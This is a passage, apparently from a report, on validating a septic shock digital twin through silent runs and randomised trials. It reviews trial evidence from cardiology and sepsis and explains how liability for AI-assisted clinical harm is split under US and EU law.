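Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. For the septic shock twin, the hospital would need to record each forecast, whether anyone saw it, and any fluid or dose change that followed. If staff acted on most warnings and pressure drops became rarer, the twin could look less accurate because its warnings had helped prevent the drops. If staff ignored most warnings and the drops still did not occur, the forecasts were probably too high. Randomly assigning units to use the twin or not, then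 comparing them, would give a firmer answer.

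## Running the twin silently, then testing whether it helps patients

Before clinicians act on a twin, a hospital can run it on live patient data and hide its output from everyone giving care. This is a *silent run*, also called a silent trial or shadow mode. *STEP* (2026), which describes such a run for software that reads tissue slides, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. According to a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is no formal guidance on how to conduct a silent run.

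Lwele and Chikweto would call a twin on a silent run a "digital shadow", because data flow from the patient to the model but nothing flows back. A silent run is therefore the last chance to measure how accurate a twin's forecasts are before staff start using them to prevent the predicted events.

### What a silent run reveals

The developers freeze the software and log what it does. Every 15 minutes, the septic shock twin's log should record:

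- when staff took each measurement and when it reached the twin;
- the forecast, both what-if predictions and the software version;
- any failure to produce a prediction, and the reason;
- each bag of fluid and change in noradrenaline dose;
- the pressure that followed.

Past records usually contain only the last two. They also may not show delays, such as the time a laboratory result took to reach the ward.

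A small technical change can make a model's predictions useless. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested software, not a digital twin, that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. On images set aside during development, its AUROC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, a research team ran it on scans of 523 kidneys from new patients without telling the clinical team the results. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney.

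The new patients were younger and their obstructed kidneys were more often on the right, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause of the poor performance was the file format. The developers had trained the model on JPEG images, and many of the new ones were PNG files. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.84. That was a weak test, because the team had used the same scans to find the fault. They therefore retrained the model and ran it silently on another 711 kidneys, where its AUROC was 0.92.

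The septic shock twin could fail in the same way if the hospital switched to drug pumps that reported noradrenaline in a different unit.

A silent run can also show whether warnings come early enough. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proposes comparing the time of a model's first signal with the time staff recognised the problem. Even accurate alerts from the twin are useless if they mostly come after a nurse has already raised the noradrenaline.

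Running the twin silently cannot show how staff would respond to its advice or whether patients would do better. It can also miss some technical faults. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an AI assistant, again not a twin, at the clinics of Penda, a healthcare provider in Kenya. The team discovered only after clinicians began using the assistant that slow computer systems were delaying its feedback.

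### How long to run it and when to move on

Missing data feeds and wrong measurement units usually show up within days, but checking the forecasts takes months. If blood pressure dropped after 30% of 50 forecasts, each for a different patient, the true rate could plausibly be between 17% and 43%. With 200 patients, the range narrows to between 24% and 36%. A unit that admits 20 patients with septic shock a month would need ten months to reach 200, and longer if only some of them had forecasts near 30%.

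Actual silent runs have lasted about as long. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a London children's hospital ran a model silently for six months, covering 1,052 admissions, and checked its accuracy month by month.

A successful silent run does not by itself justify switching the software on. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends setting acceptance criteria beforehand, naming the clinical and technical staff responsible, and having a way to switch back. The thresholds below are invented, and a real unit would have to justify its own.

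| Check on the septic shock twin | Move on if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions delivered within two minutes | At least 98% | Repair the feeds and restart the run |
| Observed drops divided by predicted drops | 0.8 to 1.25, including in patients over 65 | Recalibrate, then test on new patients |
| Average error compared with repeating the last pressure | At least 15% lower | Stop if a second version also fails |
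| True alerts that come before staff act | At least half | Stop, or change the time horizon |

These checks can justify showing staff the forecast, but they cannot establish that the comparison of fluid with noradrenaline is right, because a silent run, like past records, shows only the outcome of the treatment the patient received.

### Seeing a danger and staying silent

Suppose a research assistant opens the live log and sees an 80% risk of a pressure drop for a patient whose nurse is busy elsewhere. If the assistant says nothing and the patient deteriorates, it will look as if the hospital let the patient come to harm for the sake of clean data.

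The main reason to hide the twin's warnings from staff is that nobody yet knows whether they are any good. A false warning can also do harm, by drawing a nurse away from a sicker patient or prompting staff to give fluid that the heart cannot use. While the warnings are hidden, the patient still gets usual care and the monitor's own alarm still sounds. The case for hiding them weakens as evidence accumulates, and if the twin has reliably caught drops that staff missed, the hospital should move on to a live trial rather than extend the silent run to collect more data.

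A hospital can avoid most of these dilemmas if nobody looks at individual forecasts until the next day. Some people will see that as deliberately looking away, so the hospital should agree the arrangement with an ethics committee beforehand. The delay should apply only to predictions, not facts. If the log shows that a pump is delivering ten times the prescribed dose, the research team must tell the ward at once.

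Committees vary in how they treat silent runs. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that in the US such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, but the review board must decide whether the software is a medical device. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS test of chest X-ray software that local managers could approve as a service evaluation because the output was hidden.

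### Letting a few clinicians see it

The next stage is a small live study in which clinicians see the output and remain free to ignore it. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, sets out what researchers should report at this stage. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists what to look at: ease of use, automation bias, overrides, cases in which the model withholds a prediction, and unintended effects on work. For the septic shock twin, an observer might sit in one unit for a month and note whether doctors read the 30% forecast as the risk if they do nothing.

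Two further guidelines apply to randomised trials, SPIRIT-AI to the protocol and CONSORT-AI to the final report. Under both, researchers should specify the software, the inputs it needs, how staff interact with it and how they handle its errors. Trial reports have often left out the algorithm's version, so a hospital cannot tell whether the product on sale is the one tested.

### Choosing what to randomise

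The simplest trial randomly assigns each patient to a group where the doctor sees the twin's advice or a comparison group where the doctor doesn't. This design is vulnerable to *contamination*, where a doctor who has often seen the twin recommend noradrenaline for older patients may start choosing it for older patients in the comparison group too. If that halves the difference between the groups, the trial needs about four times as many patients to detect it.

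Researchers can reduce contamination by randomising whole intensive-care units. But patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes, so the trial needs more patients. Suppose the twin cut hospital deaths in septic shock from 43% to 38%. A trial that randomised individuals would need about 3,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If outcomes within a unit had a correlation of just 0.01, a trial with 60 units would need about 6,000 patients, or 100 per unit.

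Researchers can also run a *stepped-wedge* trial, in which every unit starts without the twin and units switch it on one after another in random order. Managers like this because every unit gets the software in the end. However, patients treated with the twin are mostly treated later in the trial, so if new sepsis guidelines appear halfway through, researchers have to separate their effect from the twin's. Alternating months with and without the twin in the same unit avoids some of this problem, but in the months without the twin, staff still remember what they learned from it.

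The Penda team randomised clinicians and ran the AI assistant silently for those in the comparison group, so the researchers could see which of that group's consultations would have triggered an alert. The same approach would help in a trial of the septic shock twin. If the twin's advice differed from usual care in only a fifth of patients and lowered those patients' risk of death by ten percentage points, the difference across the whole trial would be two points. Silent predictions in the comparison group would let researchers separately analyse the patients for whom the advice could have mattered.

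### Why the outcome has to be the patient's

A trial that measured drops in blood pressure would be far cheaper than one that measured deaths. It would take about 580 patients to detect a fall from 30% to 20% in the share who have a drop. But a unit can prevent drops by giving everyone more noradrenaline, whose side effects may leave some patients worse off. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should treat an AI tool as an intervention meant to improve patients' outcomes and work backwards from that aim. For septic shock, suitable outcomes would be survival or days alive without organ support.

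A trial can even judge software by the same kind of calculation the software makes. In AQVA, a trial of 300 patients, doctors planned stents either in the standard way or with a computer model that calculates blood flow from X-ray images. The result was poor in 6.6% of arteries planned with the model, compared with 15.1% after standard planning. A poor result was defined by the same kind of calculated flow value, so AQVA shows that planning with the model reached the target flow more often, but not that patients felt better or lived longer.

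### Heart models that guide ablation

The best-known recent trial of digital twins is TWIN-VT, whose results Johns Hopkins University researchers published in April 2026. It concerned ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Doctors usually treat it with ablation, threading a catheter into the heart and burning the tissue that causes the faulty rhythm. The researchers built a model of each patient's heart from an MRI scan, tested burns on the model, and sent the best targets to the system that guides the catheter.

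Johns Hopkins University's press release, *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial*, compares a 100% success rate in the TWIN-VT trial with a long-term rate of 60% for ordinary ablation. The trial had ten patients and no comparison group, so the 60% comes from outside the trial. According to AP's *To fix a patient's irregular heartbeat, doctors first tested its digital 'twin'*, eight patients had no arrhythmia in more than a year, and the other two each had one brief episode while healing.

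The strength of this result depends on whether those two patients count as successes. If ordinary ablation works 60% of the time, ten successes out of ten would happen by chance less than once in a hundred trials, but eight or more would happen about one time in six. The patients may also have differed from those used to estimate the 60% success rate. ReachMD's *Digital Twin–Guided VT Ablation Shows Early Feasibility* (2026) likewise notes that the group was small and uncontrolled. The trial is good evidence that doctors can use such a model in a real procedure, and it justifies a larger trial.

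Randomised trials have tested simulation-guided treatment for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. *Virtual In-Silico Modeling Guided Catheter Ablation Predicts Effective Linear Ablation Lesion Set* reports the first, in which choosing the burns by simulation was not inferior to the doctors' usual choice. *Clinical Usefulness of Computational Modeling-Guided Persistent Atrial Fibrillation Ablation* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2019), an updated analysis, was more favourable to simulation. According to the review *Digital Twin Models in Atrial Fibrillation*, the arrhythmia returned within 12 months in 14% of patients in the simulation group and 41% in the other.

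*Clinical Outcomes of Computational Virtual Mapping-Guided Catheter Ablation* (Baek, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) randomised 170 patients. One group had the standard procedure, which electrically isolates the veins that come from the lungs. The other group had the same procedure plus burns at sites the model picked out, and the review puts its recurrence rate at about half that of the standard group. But the second group had more tissue burned, so the trial cannot show how much of the difference came from the model's choice of sites and how much from the extra ablation. Separating the two would require a comparison group with extra burns at sites chosen without the model. The trial was also open-label, so people knew who was in which group.

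ESC's *Digital twin technology helps reduce the recurrence of atrial arrhythmias* (2025) reports another favourable result with the same group's software, CUVIA. It discloses that Hui-Nam Pak, an author of the 2019 and 2021 papers, is the inventor on the patent application for CUVIA. A trial by an independent group would therefore add a lot to the evidence. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Comparing Pulmonary Vein Isolation to Pulmonary Vein Isolation + OPTIMA Ablation* lists a randomised trial at Johns Hopkins as completed. That trial, like Baek's, adds model-guided burns to the standard procedure.

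### Blood flow calculated from scans

The largest trials concern narrowed heart arteries. *Digital twins for cardiac electrophysiology* counts calculating blood flow from CT scans among the most established clinical uses of digital twins, and the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends it. The calculation is accurate enough for regulators, but its benefits to patients are modest.

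In FORECAST, a UK trial that randomised 1,400 patients, those who had the CT calculation underwent 22% fewer invasive angiograms, in which doctors pass a catheter to the heart and inject dye. Skalidis and colleagues report no difference in chest pain, quality of life or cost over nine months. Patients benefit from avoiding an invasive test, but better information about their arteries did not make them feel better, probably because many would have received the same treatment anyway.

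Results are better for software that works from X-ray images taken during an angiogram. FAVOR III China randomised 3,825 patients to have their stents guided by this software or by the doctor's reading of the images. Within a year, 5.8% of the first group had died, had a heart attack or needed another procedure, compared with 8.8% of the second. This is the strongest evidence that a patient-specific model can improve outcomes.

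Support for CT planning is still growing. Fornell (2026) reports in *CCTA matches IVUS for PCI guidance* that, in the P4 trial, CT-guided stenting was noninferior to stenting guided by an ultrasound probe inside the artery, meaning that it was not worse by more than a preset margin. The trial compared two imaging methods and did not test a twin.

### Warnings of low pressure and sepsis

The trials closest to the septic shock forecast took place in operating theatres and tested Edwards Lifesciences' Hypotension Prediction Index, which predicts the same event from the arterial pressure trace. In a randomised Amsterdam trial of 68 patients, published in 2020, anaesthetists who saw the warnings followed a treatment protocol. Their patients spent a median of 8 minutes below 65 mmHg, compared with 33 minutes in the other group.

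A US trial of 214 patients in the same year found no reduction in low blood pressure. Clinicians gave treatment after only about half of the alerts. The alerts may have come too late, the treatment instructions may have been too complicated, and some clinicians may have ignored the alerts. Neither trial was large enough to show whether patients had fewer complications.

Sepsis alerts have had larger tests. The SCREEN trial, which included about 60,000 patients in Saudi Arabia, switched on an electronic alert in 45 hospital wards in random order. After statistical adjustment, patients in the alert periods were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. The alert used a simple score based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, so a hospital considering a twin should ask whether it would do better than this score.

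A study of TREWS, a learned sepsis alert at five US hospitals, found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The comparison was not randomized, and staff who respond quickly to alerts may also be quicker at everything else. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* reports that studies of the effect on patients are still scarce.

### Which of these are twins

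| What the trials tested | Does it keep updating a model of the patient? |
|---|---|
| Heart models for ablation | No, doctors build the model for one procedure |
| Blood flow from CT or X-ray images | No, it calculates from one set of images |
| Hypotension Prediction Index | No, it reads live data but uses the same formula for everybody |
| SCREEN and TREWS sepsis alerts | No, they score every patient by the same method |

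Volta Medical's software also resembles a twin, but it reads the heart's electrical signals without simulating the heart. Fierce Biotech's *Volta Medical's afib AI shows gains in cardiac ablation study* describes a trial of 370 patients in which the AI picked ablation sites. The insulin-dosing software whose randomised evaluations Vallée cites comes closer to being a twin because it keeps updating.

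Digital twins are most advanced in cardiology, but outcome evidence is rare even there. Of the 42 studies that Sarani Rad and colleagues reviewed, four linked a twin to outcomes such as death, hospital admission or long-term symptoms. In their discussion, they report that four studies described how a twin might fit into clinical systems and three formally tested usability with clinicians. In their results, however, they give the same counts for studies that reported problems with integration and usability, so even fewer may have tested these properly. They rated none of the 38 modelling studies as having a low risk of bias. Their search ended in early 2025, so it missed TWIN-VT.

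Other medical AI has the same gap. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 randomised trials, and 81% had a positive main result. Most of those results measured how well the software detected disease.

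### Whether trials are too slow

Developers object that a two-year trial tests software that is no longer in use by the time the trial ends. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) summarises an argument by Rosenthal and colleagues that evaluating a fixed model once is increasingly unrealistic. They propose letting models change during a trial, under the trial's rules and with continuous monitoring.

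That proposal answers much of the objection. The trial would compare units that use the twin, including its approved updates, with units that do not, so it would test the policy of using the twin rather than version 2.1 alone. Hospitals make the same kind of choice when they buy software that will change every few months. The trial can also be quicker than developers fear. If 60 units each treat 100 patients with septic shock a year, they could enrol the 6,000 patients in about a year.

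A policy trial can hide differences between versions of the twin. If version 2.1 saved lives and version 2.2 caused some deaths, the average could look like a small benefit. The protocol therefore has to say which changes the manufacturer may make during the trial, and the log has to record which version each patient's doctor saw. A change to the equations that compare fluid with noradrenaline should send the twin back to a silent run. The hospital can run the new version silently beside the old one and compare their forecasts for the same patients, although the comparison is imperfect because staff will still be preventing drops in blood pressure that the old version predicts.

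## Settling who answers for harm

Even a twin that has done well in a silent run and a trial will sometimes give advice that leads to harm. People can then easily confuse who decided on the treatment, who has to explain what happened, and who pays. These can be different parties. A doctor may have made the decision, the manufacturer may be the only one able to explain the twin's figures, and an insurer may pay the family.

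### One injury and four parties

Suppose a patient with septic shock has a mean arterial pressure of 67 mmHg at 14:00. The twin predicts a 12% risk that the pressure will fall below 65 within the hour with 500 ml of fluid, and a 25% risk with more noradrenaline. The doctor agrees and gives the fluid. The pressure holds, but by 16:00 fluid has leaked into the lungs and the patient needs a ventilator.

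The twin may have predicted the blood pressure correctly, but its advice was still bad for this patient because it compared the treatments on blood pressure alone, without accounting for the lungs. The manufacturer chose that measure and controlled the equations, testing and on-screen warnings. The hospital bought the product, decided to display the comparison and trained the staff. The doctor could listen to the patient's lungs and stop the infusion if the oxygen level began to fall.

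The fourth party is a data supplier, here the company whose software sends readings from the monitor, pumps and laboratory to the twin. If the patient had received a litre of fluid in the emergency department that morning but the record never reached the twin, the twin would have underestimated how much fluid the patient already had.

The family will probably ask the doctor first, because the doctor made the decision. But the doctor can explain only why fluid seemed right at the bedside. The manufacturer would have to explain the 12% figure, and the hospital would have to explain why staff saw it.

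### The doctor and the standard of care

In the US and Germany, a patient who sues a doctor generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, that the care fell below the accepted standard, and that this caused the injury. The main difference is who judges the care, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). US juries weigh the testimony of experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on independent, court-appointed experts. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and whether those doctors' view is logical.

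Doctors use both fluid and noradrenaline in septic shock, and trials have not settled which is better, so giving fluid would not by itself be negligent. Giving it to a patient with obvious signs of fluid in the lungs would be hard to defend, whatever the twin advised. The patient would also have to show that the extra fluid caused the injury, which is difficult because sepsis itself makes blood vessels leak.

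A US case about ordinary software shows how a court may divide blame. HeartWise supplied a clinic with heart-screening software that labelled each test "normal" or "abnormal". According to testimony in the Alabama Supreme Court's opinion, published by FindLaw, no independent doctor reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic. A young man with a family history of heart defects received a "normal" result and died weeks later.

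In *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023), the court let the claim against the physicians go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer. According to Mello and Guha (2024) in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, it did so because the licence left final decisions to the physicians and the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law.

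### The hospital's own negligence

A hospital usually answers for the mistakes of staff it employs, though many US doctors are independent contractors. It can also be negligent itself, and the American Council on Science and Health notes that patients can sue hospitals over how they select, maintain and update software. In one case that Mello and Guha describe, patients alleged that an Atlanta hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. In another, a patient died after someone reprogrammed an infusion pump incorrectly, causing it to deliver a lethal dose of morphine. The claim named the physicians, a technician and the clinic.

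With the septic shock twin, the hospital would be most open to blame for displaying the comparison. If the manufacturer had called the comparison exploratory and the hospital had shown the 12% and 25% figures anyway, the patient's lawyer could argue that the hospital had given a busy doctor untested advice.

### Suing the manufacturer in the United States

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, in and outside healthcare. People who sued developers struggled when they could show only that the software had made an error, because courts wanted them to identify the design flaw that caused it. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that courts have also been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, particularly when it only advises. AJMC's *FAQs About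 AI in Radiology* (2026) concludes that US law generally holds the physician liable for negligence and that vendors face limited liability.

*Lowe v. Cerner* is an important exception. A doctor at a Virginia hospital used Cerner's order-entry software to order continuous monitoring of a patient's blood oxygen. The patient did not receive it and suffered brain damage. The trial court ruled for Cerner. In Yeary's (2020) account of the ruling, the hospital had configured the software itself and used it for six years, and the software had filled in a start time based on the doctor's selections.

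In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), the Fourth Circuit revived the claim against Cerner. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Cerner ordered to stand trial in brain damage lawsuit*, two of the three judges thought a jury could reasonably find two design defects, and that an injury can have more than one cause. The opinion does not bind later courts, and it sent the case to trial without deciding whether Cerner was liable. But its reasoning would help the patient in the fluid case, because the doctor's agreement would not automatically clear the manufacturer.

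FDA review can also protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the strictest route, blocks many claims under state law. Clearance gives much less protection. If comparing treatments needed premarket approval, the manufacturer could therefore be safer from lawsuits over that riskier use than over a cleared forecast.

Plaintiffs are testing these limits in claims over newer products. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes product liability claims against OpenAI over its chatbot. A court has grouped these claims into a single proceeding in San Francisco.

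### The EU's new product liability law

From 9 December 2026, patients in much of the EU will find it easier to claim compensation from a twin's manufacturer. *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the revised product liability directive, covers software, including AI. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The patient must still show a defect, an injury and a causal link.

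A wrong prediction is not necessarily a defect. When a sound twin forecasts a 12% risk of a drop in blood pressure, the drop should occur in about one case in eight. A court would ask whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. A twin that ranks fluid against noradrenaline without accounting for the lungs might well fail that test.

The directive also helps patients prove their claims. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts can order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the patient. A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although Finland excludes this defence. It would be of little use in the fluid case, because the danger of too much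 fluid is well known.

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A twin that a hospital started using in November 2026 stays under the old law, unless a later update changes it substantially. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that faulty updates and missing security updates can make a manufacturer liable for as long as it controls the software. The directive also counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so it could apply to some hospitals that build their own twins.

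Many countries are late in turning the directive into national law. By late summer, three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had drafts, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress, according to Reed Smith. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky. A directive does not normally bind private companies until it becomes national law, so a patient in a late country might have to rely on the old rules.

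Northern Ireland also has to adopt the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. In Great Britain the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies, and it is unclear whether software sold on its own counts as a product under that Act.

National law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was negligent. The European Commission proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies involved. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over bringing the rules back.

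### How people judge a doctor who had AI advice

Researchers have tested how potential jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment in which US adults read a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times higher, and the doctor followed or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants, including 248 doctors, because doctors act as the court's experts in Germany.

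| Average rating (7 = most reasonable) | Standard dose advised, followed | Standard dose advised, rejected | Unusual dose advised, followed | Unusual dose advised, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

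The doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose was rated lowest in every group, but had also given an unusual dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. In the 2020 study, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had advised against it, a difference of 1.22 points. By 2023 this difference had shrunk to 0.42 among the US public.

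In septic shock, fluid and noradrenaline are both standard treatments, so jurors could judge two otherwise similar doctors differently depending on whether the twin agreed with them. The studies are weak evidence about actual verdicts, because participants read a short written scenario and heard no opposing experts.

The effect is stronger for missed diagnoses. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a case against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. Half sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. Where both had missed it, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. A hospital that knows its twin's error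 rates may therefore be better able to defend its doctors.

How doctors use AI can also affect whether jurors blame them. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a study of 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read a scan once, after the AI had flagged it, but 53% faulted one who had also read it before seeing the AI's result. An intensive-care unit could ask doctors to record their own choice before opening the twin's comparison. That might help their legal defence, but it would take time they may not have.

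### Changing the facts

**The doctor overrode good advice.** Suppose the twin favoured noradrenaline, the doctor gave fluid, and the patient's lungs filled. A court should ask whether fluid was reasonable at 14:00, even if the twin turned out to be right. A short note such as "heart rate rising, avoiding more noradrenaline" would help the doctor show this. Not following an unvalidated comparison can hardly be negligent, but that could change if trials showed that the advice saves lives. Mello and Guha think courts might eventually treat failure to adopt helpful tools as harmful.

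**The patient was outside the stated group.** If the validation statement excludes pregnant patients and a doctor uses the comparison for one, more of the responsibility falls on the doctor and the hospital. The manufacturer may still share it, because EU product law considers how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and a twin that displays confident figures for excluded patients encourages this misuse.

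A pressure sensor mounted 10 cm too high reads about 7 mmHg too low, so a true pressure of 70 mmHg appears as 63 and the twin may recommend fluid the patient does not need. If staff mounted the sensor badly, the hospital is the obvious defendant. German law presumes a mistake when harm comes from a risk the hospital could fully control, which often covers equipment. If the sensor itself was defective, its maker may be liable, and the twin's manufacturer could be too if the software should have detected that the reading disagreed with the arm cuff. Under the directive, a patient can claim the full amount from any liable company, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

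### Three views of who should answer

One view is that the clinician stays responsible. The doctor can examine the patient and refuse the advice, and the family has one identifiable person to ask. This view also fits most current malpractice law. But it assumes that the doctor can catch the twin's errors, and no doctor can check an estimate of circulating blood volume in a few minutes. The person who approves the software's advice, often called the "human in the loop", then takes the blame for faults that other people built in. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology studies, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you".

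Others want responsibility to follow control, so that each party answers for what it could have changed. In the fluid case, the manufacturer would answer for ignoring the lungs and the doctor for failing to examine them. This is fairer, but it can leave an injured patient with four defendants who blame one another. Hogan Lovells notes that it is hard to establish what caused an injury when many people and companies are behind an AI-assisted decision. A twin makes this harder, because the 12% came from the manufacturer's equations, the supplier's data and the treatments staff had already given.

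A third approach is for the hospital, the manufacturer or an insurer to pay without proof of fault. New Zealand compensates patients for many treatment injuries this way. The EU directive follows this approach only in part, since it covers manufacturers and still requires a defect. The main objection is that an organisation that pays for every injury regardless of its conduct has less financial reason to be careful. Charging higher premiums to those with more injuries would restore some of that incentive. The patient would still have to show that the fluid, not the sepsis, caused the injury.

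These views conflict less if each applies to a different duty. The doctor can still make the decision, the parties that controlled each part can owe an explanation, and an organisation with insurance can pay the patient, then recover the money from the others. Current law in most countries does not divide these duties so clearly, but a hospital can arrange some of this by contract.

### A validation statement as a dividing line

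Vallée's proposed validation statement, which lists the patients, treatments and time horizon a twin has been tested for, could also divide responsibility. Vallée calls it an "epistemic contract", an agreement about what users can rely on the twin for. Within the stated limits, developers would be responsible for the model's structure, causal assumptions and testing. Clinicians would be responsible for checking that the patient matches those the twin was tested for, and for weighing its output against what else they know. Outside the limits, more of the responsibility would fall on the clinician and the hospital.

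This would stop a manufacturer from selling an opaque twin with vague limits and then blaming the doctor who relied on it. But the manufacturer writes the statement, and could list so many exclusions that they covered almost every injury. A hospital should therefore compare the exclusions with its own admissions before buying. If a third of its septic shock patients are excluded, the product is unsuitable, even if the limits are clearly written.

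The statement does not bind patients, who never agreed to it. Under the EU directive, a company cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. In the US, the *Sampson* ruling shows that a licence between a developer and a clinic can affect what a patient can claim.

### What to agree before switching on

The hospital should name a clinical owner for the twin, such as a senior intensive-care doctor, with the power to turn it off. A committee that includes intensive-care doctors and nurses, a data specialist, an equipment engineer and a lawyer should approve each use separately. Its minutes should record what evidence it accepted and who disagreed. *AI-Enabled Digital Twins in Healthcare* (2026), a review, attributes recurring failures of twins more to a poor fit between factors such as evidence, decision authority and governance than to a lack of computing power.

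Mello and Guha suggest judging a tool by how likely it is to make errors, how likely people are to catch them in time, how much harm they would cause, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. Errors in the comparison of fluid with noradrenaline are unlikely to be caught in time and could cause serious harm, so the committee might approve the forecast and refuse the comparison.

The contract with the manufacturer should include an *indemnity*, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. Mello and Guha propose that developers pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals for poor deployment or misuse. They also suggest minimum insurance for developers, since an indemnity is worthless if the company cannot pay. They believe hospitals have bargaining power because many developers compete for contracts.

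Hospitals should read developers' disclaimers closely. Hogan Lovells advises developers to state clearly that their tools do not replace medical judgement, and notes that a licence protected HeartWise. In an interview with Stanford HAI, Michelle Mello advises hospitals to use their contracts to avoid disclaimers that shift liability to users. A fair compromise would leave the treatment decision with the doctor and make the manufacturer pay for faults in its model.

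The contract needs a separate clause giving the hospital access to the logs, including the inputs, the software version and the displayed figures for any patient, even after the contract ends or the company closes. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short, because the directive gives patients three years to sue, counted from when they learn, or should have learned, of the injury, the defect and who is liable.

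The table shows how a hospital might divide the duties for the septic shock twin. Courts would not have to follow this division, but staff would know what they are answerable for.

| Party | Decides | Explains after an injury | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | What the twin compares, and for which patients | How that version reached its figures | If the model, its warnings or an update was at fault |
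| Data supplier | How readings reach the twin | Which readings were late, wrong or missing | If its software lost or altered a reading |
| Approving committee | Whether staff see the forecast, the comparison or neither | Why it accepted the evidence | The hospital pays for poor selection |
| Clinical owner | When to suspend the twin | What training and warnings staff received | The hospital pays for poor supervision |
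| Equipment engineers | Whether sensors and pumps are fit for use | The sensor's maintenance record | The hospital pays for poor maintenance |
| Treating doctor | Fluid, noradrenaline or neither | To the family, why the treatment suited this patient | The employer or insurer pays if care fell below the standard |

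## Protecting patients' privacy, consent and equal treatment

Patients are not party to the contract between the hospital and the manufacturer, but the twin runs on their data and influences their care. Before staff use the septic shock twin, the hospital has to decide what data to keep, what to tell patients, and how to check that the twin works equally well for different patient groups.

Published debate has focused on data. *A survey on ethical digital twins in healthcare* (Maung, Richard and Pan, 2026) reviewed 75 papers, of which 70 mentioned data privacy and security, 30 bias and fairness, and 26 ongoing forms of consent. These counts reflect researchers' concerns and do not measure how often patients are harmed.

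### What the twin may collect and keep

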